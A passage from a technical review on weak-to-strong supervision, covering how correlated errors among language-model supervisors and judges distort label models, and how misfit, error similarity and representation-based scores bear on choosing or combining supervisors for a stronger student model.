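Adding supervisors that follow the rule makes the estimates more precise but doesn't correct them, and neither does adding a good supervisor. Suppose a fourth supervisor ignores length and is right 95% of the time, both when the rule is right and when it is wrong. It agrees with the rule on 59% of the examples, so the label model estimates its accuracy at 59% and ranks it last. An error like this would mislead RAVEN's student too.

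### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42.3% on Hugging Face. Picking wrong options at random would give 33% and 12.7%. Part of the excess arises because some wrong options would look right to almost anyone, but a label model still counts the matching answers as evidence of accuracy.

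Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that weak supervisors share fewer mistakes than strong models do. For two Helm models from different companies, it predicts that their wrong answers match 74% of the time if each is one standard deviation above the average accuracy, and 52% if each is one below, which is still well above chance. Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more similar as models improve. Models from the same company shared more mistakes in Kim and colleagues' study, but one of the most extreme pairs came from two different companies, Google and Writer, and gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between those two models.

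This measure doesn't show how often two models are wrong at the same time, which is what matters in a yes/no task, where two wrong answers always match. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured that directly for nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people served as the true label. Kohli summarises the results as a number of effective votes:

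effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The number of effective votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges would have nine effective votes if their errors were independent and one if they always erred together. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

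Kohli repeated the analysis on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two chatbot replies. The last row of the table gives the accuracy a majority vote would have had if the judges had voted independently with the same error rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Best single judge, % | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
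| Majority vote, % | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid-Skene, % | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Majority vote if independent, % | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Dawid and Skene's model did about as well as majority voting, and both did much worse than the best judge on three of the four datasets. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

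The correlations also varied between pairs of judges, from 0.16 to 0.60, and the three highest were all between models from different developers. Differences this large can reverse a ranking. For example, three supervisors might answer yes/no questions with accuracies of 72%, 68% and 68%, with an error correlation of 0.60 between the two weaker supervisors and 0.39 between each of them and the best one. The square-root formula would then estimate their accuracies at 80%, 90% and 90%, ranking the best supervisor last.

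These correlations may overstate how many real mistakes the judges share. People often disagreed about the sentences, and judges that share a reasonable minority reading count as making the same error. But on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the number of effective votes rose only to 2.67.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of ability. Fifteen models answered 305 four-option questions, with accuracies from 57.7% to 90.5%. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, but it would have been right on more than 98% if their errors had been independent. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option.

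The majority vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so a trainer who couldn't tell which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a random pick. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover the models' collective knowledge, but they report results only for majority voting. A label model might have improved on the vote by using the large differences in accuracy between models.

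Combining different kinds of models may not make supervisors' errors much more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared how ordinary language models and Jev, a classifier-like model that returns only probabilities, graded texts against written criteria. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Jev and the language models also gave lower grades than the human raters on most of the graded scales, so some of these "errors" may reflect a shared interpretation of the scale.

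None of these studies examined pools of small models fine-tuned on the same task, although most weak-to-strong experiments produce their supervisors this way. Such models might share fewer errors because they are weaker, or they might share more because they learned from the same examples.

### Numerical answers

When labels are numerical, one supervisor's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but errors in the same direction don't cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models. Eleven of the models had fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the group is closer to typical weak supervisors than Kohli's judges are.

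The researchers measured errors in powers of ten and split each one into the model's overall bias, the error it repeats whenever it answers a given question, and a random remainder. For the median model, the repeated error made up 90.6% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore reduced its error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

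Different models also tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and even after the researchers removed this trend, different models' errors were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. None of 4,928 mixtures of models did significantly better than a team of only the best model.

A shared error makes two supervisors' numerical estimates move together, just as it raises their agreement rate in a yes/no task. The models' shared tendency to compress the scale of the true values is even harder to detect. When the true quantity is ten times larger, their estimates are only about three to six times larger. Li and Cai's result on numerical labels leaves the overall scale of the true values unknown without true labels, so comparing these models with each other wouldn't reveal the compression.

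### A check that needs four supervisors

With three supervisors, the trainer can't test for independence at all, because independent errors can explain almost any set of three agreement rates, including the ones that reversed the ranking. Four supervisors give six rates for four accuracies, which leaves two to spare. In the one-coin model, independence implies

m₁₂m₃₄ = m₁₃m₂₄ = m₁₄m₂₃

because all three products equal a₁a₂a₃a₄. Add a fourth supervisor to the original example, with 75% accuracy and independent errors. All three products are then 0.096. If supervisors 2 and 3 share errors and agree on 80% of the examples, the last product rises to 0.240 while the other two stay at 0.096. The trainer can see that something is wrong without a single true label.

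The check doesn't show which pair is responsible, because the product that stands out contains both m₁₄ and m₂₃. Shared errors between supervisors 1 and 4 would explain the same agreement rates with very different accuracies:

| Supervisor | Accuracy if 2 and 3 share errors, % | Accuracy if 1 and 4 share errors, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 75 |
| 2 | 80 | 97 |
| 3 | 70 | 82 |
| 4 | 75 | 66 |

If both classes are equally common, the two explanations predict exactly the same votes, so more examples can't distinguish them. To tell them apart, we can add a fifth supervisor with independent errors, as long as only one pair of supervisors shares errors. If supervisors 2 and 3 are that pair, the check fails for every set of four supervisors that contains both and holds for the other sets.

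Jaffe and colleagues prove which kinds of dependence the check detects when supervisors form groups around hidden sources. Unless the numbers happen to cancel, it detects a single pair that shares a source, or two pairs that each share a different source. It misses any case where three or more of the four supervisors share a source. It would therefore show no sign of dependence among the three supervisors that judge solutions by length and the good one that doesn't.

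The check can also miss weak dependence. When supervisors 2 and 3 agree 66% of the time, the point at which supervisor 1 no longer ranks first, the last product is 0.128 instead of 0.096. With 1,000 examples, the sampling error of that difference is about 0.017, so a trainer who applied the usual 5% significance threshold would miss the problem about half the time.

### Grouping supervisors that share a source

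Jaffe and colleagues turn this check into a method for larger pools. They score each pair of supervisors by adding up how much the products differ across every set of four that contains the pair. They use covariances instead of agreement rates, so the classes don't have to be equally common. Pairs that share a source tend to get high scores, and a clustering algorithm uses the scores to divide the pool into groups.

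The method then fits a Dawid-Skene model twice. Within each group, it first treats the hidden source as the true label and estimates how closely each supervisor follows it. It then treats the inferred sources as the supervisors and estimates their accuracies. This works only if each supervisor belongs to a single group and depends on the truth only through that group's source, and if the sources make independent errors. The second stage also can't estimate accuracies from only two sources, and the theoretical guarantee for the scores is vacuous with three or fewer groups.

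In simulations with 20 classifiers, the method came close to the best possible accuracy when up to six shared a source. It did worse with larger groups, where it started to get the grouping wrong. The researchers also tested it on three datasets of possible cancer mutations from the DREAM challenge, one of which had 124 classifiers. Its balanced error, averaged over the two classes, was 1.6%, 2.3% and 1.8%, compared with 1.7%, 2.8% and 2.3% for a method that assumed independence. The best single classifier scored 1.7%, 1.8% and 2.5%, so the grouping method beat it on two of the three datasets.

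Grouping also helps when choosing a small set of supervisors. To choose five classifiers for a simple vote, the researchers took the best from each group and kept the five with the highest estimated accuracy. On the second dataset, this gave an error of 2.8%, compared with 4.1% when they picked the top five assuming independence.

### Learning individual dependencies

Supervisors that share errors don't always form clear groups. In data programming, where the supervisors are hand-written rules, researchers have tried to find dependencies one pair at a time. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022) describes three ways to do this: users can specify the dependencies, an algorithm can learn them from the votes, or a program can infer them from the rules' source code.

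Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, learn the dependencies between sources from their votes. For each source in turn, their algorithm predicts its label from the other sources' labels. Because the true label is unknown, the algorithm sums the probabilities over both of its possible values. Each possible link between two sources has its own strength, and a penalty pushes the weak ones to zero. Links that remain above a threshold go into the label model.

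The proof that this finds the right links assumes that the model can represent the true pattern of dependence, that every real link has some minimum strength, and that each source's label adds information about the links. With n sources and only pairwise links, the number of examples that guarantees success grows roughly as n log n, and halving the minimum strength quadruples that number. In real applications, learning the dependencies raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points.

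Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, invert the table of covariances between the sources' labels. If the table also included the true label, an entry of the inverse would be zero whenever two sources had no direct link. Without it, the inverse is the difference between two tables, one that is mostly zeros and contains the links, and another that has a simple product form and reflects the sources' common dependence on the truth. The algorithm separates the two tables, and accounting for the links it found raised F1 by up to 4.64 points compared with assuming the sources were independent.

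The separation is possible only if links are rare. A mistake common to the whole pool affects every pair, so it doesn't fit in the sparse table. Varma and colleagues also guarantee a unique answer only with at least 41d² sources, where d is the largest number of links that any source has, and more if the sources differ in accuracy or in how strongly they correlate. Even if each source has at most one link, that is at least 41 sources. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might work with fewer, but a trainer with five weak models has no guarantee that it will.

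### Discounting near-duplicates

A simpler remedy is to count near-identical supervisors as one. High agreement alone isn't enough to identify them, because two very accurate supervisors also agree. An upper limit on accuracy, known from another source, can help. On a yes/no task, two better-than-chance supervisors with independent errors can agree on 99% of the examples only if both are right at least 99% of the time. If the task is too hard for them to be that accurate, they must share errors.

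The trainer could also look at how the supervisors were made, much as programs infer dependencies from a rule's source code. Two models with the same base model and training data are likely to share errors. But this check would have missed the Google and Writer models. Kohli also found that keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

Partial duplicates are harder to handle. By Kohli's formula, two supervisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.49 are worth 2 / 1.49, or about 1.34 votes, so each should count as about two thirds of a vote. But the trainer can't measure that correlation without true labels. Merging supervisors can also leave too few for the square-root formula, as merging supervisors 2 and 3 in the original pool would.

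### Allowing for difficult examples

Supervisors can fail together because some examples are hard. Suppose three supervisors are each right on 95% of easy examples and 55% of hard ones, and half the examples are hard. Each supervisor's overall accuracy is 75%. Even if their errors are independent at each level of difficulty, any two agree on 70.5% of all examples, compared with 62.5% if their errors were independent overall. The square-root formula therefore overestimates their accuracy as 82%.

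A label model can correct for this by treating difficulty as another hidden variable, but it then has to assume that errors are independent given both the true label and the difficulty. If it also assumes that difficulty only lowers accuracy towards chance, it can't represent misleading examples on which most supervisors are wrong.

Kohli's results suggest that difficulty explains only a small part of the errors that language models share. The predictions for independent voting already allowed for three levels of difficulty, which accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Ten levels accounted for 13.5%. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and different examples may be hard for models.

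Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, study a related problem, where a trainer asks one model about the same example several times. Seven open models each judged ten times per item whether an answer matched a reference. On a balanced set of items, the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. When a label model assumed independence, its 95% intervals for the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers excluded the measured rate in all 42 settings.

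Their alternative gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, which can be bell-shaped or U-shaped, and adds one parameter for the correlation between repeated judgements. On the balanced set, 90% of its intervals for that error rate and for the share of correct answers contained the measured values. The method assumes that the beta distribution fits and that the correlation is the same for correct and incorrect answers. It also needs at least five judgements per item if the correlation is unknown, and it fails when a model gives the same answer every time, because repeated questions then add no information.

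### Lessons from diagnostic testing

Medical researchers face the same problem when they have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. They use latent-class models, such as Dawid and Skene's, which treat the patient's true condition as the hidden label. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites Albert and Dodd (2004) for the warning that hidden dependence can bias these models' estimates. The same warning applies to language models used as judges.

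In simulations, three judges decided whether an AI agent had completed its tasks, and a model that assumed the judges' errors were independent estimated the agent's success rate. As the dependence between judges grew, the average error of that estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. The average error stayed within about one point when the estimate also used human labels for a random 10% of the tasks.

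When no labels are available, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single estimate. The evaluator sets a limit on how far the votes may depart from independence and keeps every success rate consistent with the votes under that limit. In one example, assuming independence gave an estimate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%, and a limit matched to the simulated dependence gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. The evaluator can't learn the limit from the same votes, so it has to come from another source, such as earlier tasks with human labels.

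A trainer could apply the same idea to a ranking by calculating how much shared error would overturn it. With the agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 80% from the reversed ranking, the square-root formula puts supervisor 2 first. If only supervisors 2 and 3 share errors, supervisor 1 is the best whenever the correlation between those errors exceeds about 0.44. Kohli found correlations as high as 0.60 between models from different developers, so the trainer shouldn't trust this ranking without outside evidence, such as true labels for some of the examples where supervisors 1 and 2 disagree.

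## Whether a good supervisor agrees with the student or differs from it

A supervisor can share errors with its student as well as with other supervisors, and researchers give opposite advice about whether to choose one that agrees with the student. Low-loss selection and RAVEN favour the supervisor whose labels are closest to the student's predictions. However, Charikar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least the amount the two still disagree after training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) also reports that students gained more when their supervisors made different mistakes than they did.

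### Why misfit can equal the gain

Charikar and colleagues measure both error and misfit as average squared differences. Write g for the supervisor's labels, s for the trained student's predictions and f for the true answer. Expanding the square gives

E[(g − f)²] = E[(s − f)²] + E[(g − s)²] + 2c

where c = E[(g − s)(s − f)]. The supervisor's error is therefore the student's error plus the misfit plus 2c. This is true of any three sets of numbers, so it is only useful once we know something about c.

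Two assumptions fix the sign of c. The student must be able to represent the truth exactly, and the functions it can learn must form a convex set, meaning that it can also learn any weighted average of two of them. Suppose training finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels. Moving a small fraction t of the way from s towards f gives another function the student could have learned, so this move can't reduce the misfit. It changes the misfit by

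2tc + t² E[(s − f)²]

When t is very small, the first term dominates, so c can't be negative. This gives the general inequality:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the student is linear, it can also move away from f, and the same argument with a negative t shows that c can't be positive either, so c is 0 and the gain equals the misfit. With other convex sets, the gain can be larger. Suppose a student must give every example the same number between 0 and 1, the truth is always 0.5, and the supervisor's label is always 2. The student learns to answer 1. Its error is 0.25 and the supervisor's is 2.25, so the gain is 2 while the misfit is 1.

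The assumption that the student can represent the truth is harder to satisfy. If a perfect supervisor trains a student that can't represent the truth, the misfit measures how much worse the student is. In simulations by Charikar and colleagues, the misfit matched the student's loss when the better model was the supervisor. The same thing happened with the simpler model as supervisor when they cut the pretraining data from 20,000 examples to 1,250, because the simpler model then learned the better representation. So a large misfit can mean that the student corrected its supervisor or that it failed to learn from it.

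Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for students that can only come close to the truth, but it adds a large correction. If the student's best possible error is 0.01 and the supervisor's error is 0.40, the correction in their proof is at least 0.146, even with unlimited data.

### Why misfit alone doesn't pick the best supervisor

Suppose the exact equality holds for three supervisors:

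| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error | Share of error removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 42 |

Supervisor 2 produces the best student. Choosing the supervisor with the smallest misfit means picking supervisor 1, and choosing the one with the largest means picking supervisor 3, whose student improves most on its supervisor but is still the worst of the three. Choosing the most accurate supervisor also fails, because supervisor 1 is the most accurate but its student corrects so little of the supervisor's error.

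The trainer can measure misfit without true labels, but the formula also requires each supervisor's error. A rough idea of the errors may be enough. The misfits of supervisors 1 and 2 differ by 0.15, so a trainer who knew that supervisor 2's error was at most 0.15 higher than supervisor 1's could choose supervisor 2 without knowing either error. For yes/no labels coded +1 and −1, squared error is four times the error rate, so the trainer could calculate the errors from a label model's estimated error rates. Any errors the supervisors share would then distort the choice.

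### Using misfit to choose between trained students

Charikar and colleagues tested this kind of selection on three datasets for predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a model pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were eight much smaller models. The researchers trained a student on each supervisor's labels, subtracted the misfit from the supervisor's error, and picked the student with the smallest result.

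This picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv, it picked the fourth best of the eight students, with an error of 5.00 compared with 3.84 for the best. The formula was also far from exact. On ESOL, it gave an upper limit of −0.89 for the chosen student's error, but the actual error was 1.39. Always choosing the largest supervisor would have picked the same students on Lipop and ESOL, and a slightly better one on FreeSolv, with an error of 4.78.

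This selection rule uses supervisor errors measured against true labels, so it isn't label-free. It also has little practical use, because a trainer with those labels could measure each student's error directly.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, so the result covers classification. It also replaces the convexity assumption with one about mixtures of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

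Neither result implies that a simple disagreement rate equals the gain in accuracy. In a yes/no task, the two are equal only if the student is right every time it disagrees with its supervisor.

### Comparing mistakes before training

Measuring misfit requires a trained student for every supervisor. Goel and colleagues instead compare the supervisor with the student before weak-to-strong training. Their metric, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), measures how much more often two models agree than we would expect from their accuracy.

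Suppose every question has K options, and write p₁(k) and p₂(k) for the probabilities that the two models give to option k. The observed agreement is the average of Σₖ p₁(k) p₂(k) over all questions. Write p̄₁ and p̄₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. The agreement expected by chance is then

chance = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (K − 1)

and the measure is

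CAPA = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

CAPA is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. It is positive when they agree more often and negative when they agree less often.

The trainer can compute the observed agreement from unlabelled examples, but the agreement expected by chance depends on which options are correct. Suppose two models answer yes/no questions with complete confidence and agree on 74% of them. If one is right 70% of the time and the other 80%, the expected agreement is 62% and CAPA is 0.32. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, the expected agreement is 74% and CAPA is 0. A trainer who knows only the agreement rate can't distinguish these cases. Estimating the accuracies of three models with the square-root formula wouldn't help, because it finds the accuracies that make every pair agree exactly as often as chance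 predicts, so CAPA would be 0 for every pair.

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language datasets. The correlation between CAPA and the student's improvement was −0.85, so students improved more when their mistakes were less like the supervisor's. Controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant. Squaring these figures suggests that similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation in improvement on its own, but only 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

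These correlations mix differences between tasks with differences between supervisors. On a task where the student starts badly, it has more room to improve and probably disagrees more with a supervisor fine-tuned for that task. CAPA could then predict which tasks benefit most from weak-to-strong training without predicting which supervisor to use on a given task. Goel and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that similarity causes the smaller gains.

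### What students learn from different supervisors

A supervisor that differs from the student might help because the student learns something new from its labels, beyond elicitation of knowledge the student already has. Goel and colleagues tested whether students also pick up knowledge that only the supervisor has. They compared each weakly trained student with its supervisor and with a copy of the student trained on true labels.

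On test examples where the supervisor was wrong and the copy trained on true labels was right, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to elicitation, since the student couldn't have learned them from the supervisor. On examples where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge from the supervisor. But two training runs of the same model rarely make exactly the same mistakes, so the student may have gotten some of these answers right by chance rather than by learning them from the supervisor.

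Elicitation also contributes more because it applies to more examples. The average accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Student before weak-to-strong training | 75.1 |
| Supervisor | 79.2 |
| Student after weak-to-strong training | 82.5 |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3 |
| Ceiling with the supervisor's knowledge added | 89.2 |

If the last row counts every example that either the supervisor or the copy trained on true labels got right, then only the supervisor was right on about 2.9% of examples, and only the copy on about 10%. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives roughly 1.2 points of accuracy from the supervisor's extra knowledge and 7.2 from elicitation. Differences between the models could still matter more if training methods made better use of them. The students were about equally accurate in the two cases on the training examples, but on new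 examples they relied more often on what they already knew.

Such differences may be shrinking, since Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and harder questions explained little of the trend. In weak-to-strong training, however, the supervisor is much weaker than the student, so their errors might not become more alike in the same way.

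### When the student acts as judge

A trainer could avoid this comparison by asking the student to grade the supervisors' answers. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models did this better than smaller ones, but Goel and colleagues show that model judges prefer answers from models similar to themselves. In the Goel study, nine judges marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing an answer key. Similarity was measured on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

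Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. With the models' accuracy controlled for, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though on the multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

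More capable judges gave more weight to accuracy, so a strong student might be less biased than a weak one. But the preference for similar models remained significant even for the largest judges. If a student picked a supervisor because the two were similar, training on the supervisor's labels would do little to correct the misconceptions they share.

### A label-free measure of what the supervisor misses

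The score from *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* doesn't require true labels or a trained student. It measures how much the student could learn that the supervisor can't. The theory assumes that both models keep their representations fixed and learn only a linear function of them.

For each model, the calculation starts with a table K of how similar its representations are for every pair of the n examples. From this it forms the matrix

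P = (K/n)(K/n + βI)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and β sets how strongly weak patterns shrink. Multiplying a list of labels by P keeps the part that the model can easily learn. A pattern with strength λ in K/n keeps a fraction λ/(λ + β) of its size. With β = 0.1, a pattern of strength 0.9 keeps 90% of its size and one of strength 0.01 keeps about 9%.

Let P_w be the supervisor's matrix and P_s the student's. Then (I − P_w)y is the part of the true labels y that the supervisor can't learn, and P_s(I − P_w)y is the part of this error that the student copies. The researchers prove that the size of this copied error determines how far the student's predictions are from those of the same model trained on true labels. Since y is unknown, their score is the largest factor by which P_s(I − P_w) can stretch any list of labels. A low score means the supervisor can learn nearly everything the student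 can. The supervisor can also use features the student lacks without raising the score, because the student can't copy errors that depend on them.

In one case from the paper, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16. The misfit is 0.24 on new examples, as the identity predicts, but almost 0 on the training examples. The student has so many irrelevant features that it can memorise the supervisor's training labels, yet these features barely affect its predictions on new examples. A trainer should therefore measure misfit on examples that the student hasn't trained on.

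This score correlated strongly with student error in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors. That setup is closer to the trainer's problem than a comparison across tasks. The students were MolBERT on three molecular datasets, a text-embedding model on two sets of moral judgements, and Qwen-7B on three sets of questions and reviews. Among the smaller language models that supervised Qwen-7B, the score also predicted student error much better than the size of the supervisor's representations did.

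Some of this success depended on true labels. In the Qwen experiment, the researchers tried up to 98 combinations of settings for each dataset and reported the best result, which a trainer without labels couldn't identify. The worst combinations still had a rank correlation of about 0.6. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the score would then rank the better of two randomly chosen supervisors higher about 71% of the time.

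The paper compares the score with measures of model size, so it's unclear how much the score adds to an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy. A supervisor with better representations is probably both more accurate and a better teacher. The score also requires access to both models' internal representations, which rules out human supervisors and models available only through an online service.

### When the supervisor's errors are noise

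A supervisor that can learn the task may still make mistakes because its own training labels were noisy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, find that the student then benefits from using different features from the supervisor's. In their example of identifying a car's brand, the student uses the logo and the supervisor uses the car's design. The supervisor's errors then depend on details of the design that the student doesn't use, so they look like random noise to the student and average out.

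Suppose the supervisor uses d_w independent features and learns from n true labels with noise variance σ², and the student uses d_s features and learns from N of the supervisor's labels. Write d for the overlap between their features. For normally distributed features, the errors caused by noise are

supervisor: σ² d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

student: σ² [d + (d_s/N)(d_w − d)] / (n − d_w − 1)

The student inherits all of the supervisor's noise in the features they share, however many examples the supervisor labels, but the noise in the student's other features shrinks with more labels. With 200 supervisor features, 100 student features and 10,000 weak labels, the student inherits about 6% of the supervisor's noise error if they share 10 features, and about 46% if they share 90.

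This appears to contradict *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where a good supervisor covers as many of the student's features as possible, but the two papers study different errors. A supervisor with too few features can't learn part of the true answer, while one that shares many features with the student passes on more of the supervisor's noise. The ideal supervisor would share only the features that predict the true answer. Some overlap is necessary because a linear function of one set of features can't equal a linear function of another if the two sets are uncorrelated.

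The label-free measure could give that ideal supervisor a bad score because it penalises a supervisor for every pattern that the student can learn and the supervisor can't, even patterns irrelevant to the task. The trainer would need true labels to know which patterns matter.

Dong and colleagues confirm their formulas in simulations where noise causes most of the error. These conditions are extreme. Judging from the description of the set-up, the true answers have a variance of only about 0.0003, compared with 0.01 for the noise. When they reduced the noise variance to 0.0004, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor. They also trained a student to estimate ages from photographs, using five image models of different sizes as supervisors, and report that the PGR was closely related to the number of features and their overlap.

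### Why gain and final accuracy can favour different supervisors

The supervisor with the higher PGR can have the worse student, because supervisors differ in how many features they use and how many they share with the student. Suppose supervisor A uses 200 features and shares 20 with the student, while supervisor B uses 50 and shares 10. With plenty of data, Dong and colleagues' formulas give supervisor errors proportional to 200 and 50, and student errors proportional to 20 and 10. Supervisor A has the higher PGR, about 0.9 against 0.8, but supervisor B's student has half the squared error.

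Gain over the student's own starting accuracy avoids this problem, because one student on one task starts at the same accuracy whichever supervisor the trainer chooses. The supervisor that produces the largest gain therefore also produces the best final accuracy. Goel and colleagues measure gains this way in their table of average accuracies, so their work is more relevant to choosing a supervisor than a study of gains over the supervisor would be, although their correlations also compare different tasks.

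The misfit identity shows when each kind of advice is right. Suppose the student removes a share h of its supervisor's error. Then

misfit = h × supervisor's error

student's error = (1 − h) × supervisor's error

If h is the same for every supervisor, the supervisor with the smallest misfit has the lowest error and produces the best student. For example, if h is 0.5, supervisors with errors of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 have misfits of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and each student's error equals its supervisor's misfit. If the supervisors are equally accurate but h varies, the one with the largest misfit produces the best student. For example, if two supervisors both have an error of 0.40 and their misfits are 0.10 and 0.30, their students' errors are 0.30 and 0.10.

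Real pools can vary in both ways. RAVEN's image supervisors were probably closer to the case where h is constant, since they were the same kind of model and the more accurate ones trained more accurate students. In Li and Cai's simulations, supervisor accuracy predicted teaching value much less well when the inherited share of the error varied widely. A trainer therefore has more reason to favour a supervisor that agrees with the student when the candidates are similar models that differ in accuracy, and more reason to favour one that differs from the student when the candidates are dissimilar models of about equal accuracy. Both rules assume that the student can represent the truth well enough for misfit to measure improvement.

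## Whether choosing supervisors beats combining them or filtering their labels

A trainer who chooses one supervisor discards any useful information in the others' labels and trains on all of the chosen supervisor's mistakes. The trainer could instead average all the supervisors' labels, perhaps giving more weight to better supervisors, or judge each label separately and train only on those that look trustworthy.

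### When an average beats the best supervisor

Suppose k supervisors give numerical labels. Each has the same error variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two supervisors' errors. If the errors average out to zero for each supervisor, the variance of the average label's error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

The variance of the supervisors' average error equals σ², the variance of a single supervisor's error, divided by the number of effective votes in Kohli's formula. With three supervisors, averaging reduces the variance to a third of σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 73% if the correlation between their errors is 0.6.

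When supervisors differ in quality, averaging their labels can be worse than using the best supervisor alone. Suppose the best of three has an error variance of 1 and the other two have a variance of v. If their errors are independent, the average has a variance of (1 + 2v)/9, which is lower than the best supervisor's when v is less than 4. With a correlation of 0.6, that limit drops to about 1.56. Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations at least that high between small models on numerical questions, so a modest lead in quality could justify using only the best supervisor.

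Unequal weights can keep weaker supervisors from doing harm, but the best weight for a weaker supervisor may be zero. For two supervisors whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, with s₁ smaller, the weaker one's best weight falls to zero when the correlation between their errors reaches s₁/s₂. If its errors are typically twice as large, a correlation of 0.5 is enough. The trainer has to know the variances and the correlation to find the best weights, whereas equal weights require no estimates.

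For a linear student, the same formulas apply to the errors it inherits from each supervisor, so averaging supervisors doesn't help if it only removes errors the student would have filtered out anyway.

### Five supervisors and one student

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared single supervisors with combinations. The student, Qwen-7B, learned to decide whether a proposed answer to a science question was correct. The supervisors were five models with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples with true labels, and they then labelled another 5,000 examples for the student.

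The researchers combined the labels in three ways. The simplest was to average the losses from all supervisors, which for cross-entropy is the same as training on the average label. The second was FlyingSquid, the label model based on agreement within triplets of supervisors. The third was their own Bayesian method, in which the student gives each class k a positive number αₖ instead of a probability. These numbers describe a distribution over possible probabilities. Values of 8 and 2 imply a probability of 80% for the first class, and so do 80 and 20, but the larger numbers represent more certainty.

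If a supervisor chooses class k, the main part of the Bayesian loss is −log(αₖ/α₀), where α₀ is the sum of α over all classes. This is ordinary cross-entropy with αₖ/α₀ as the student's probability. The Bayesian loss adds a second term that penalises large α values for the classes the supervisor didn't choose. When supervisors disagree, each one's label penalises the classes the others chose, which makes the student less certain.

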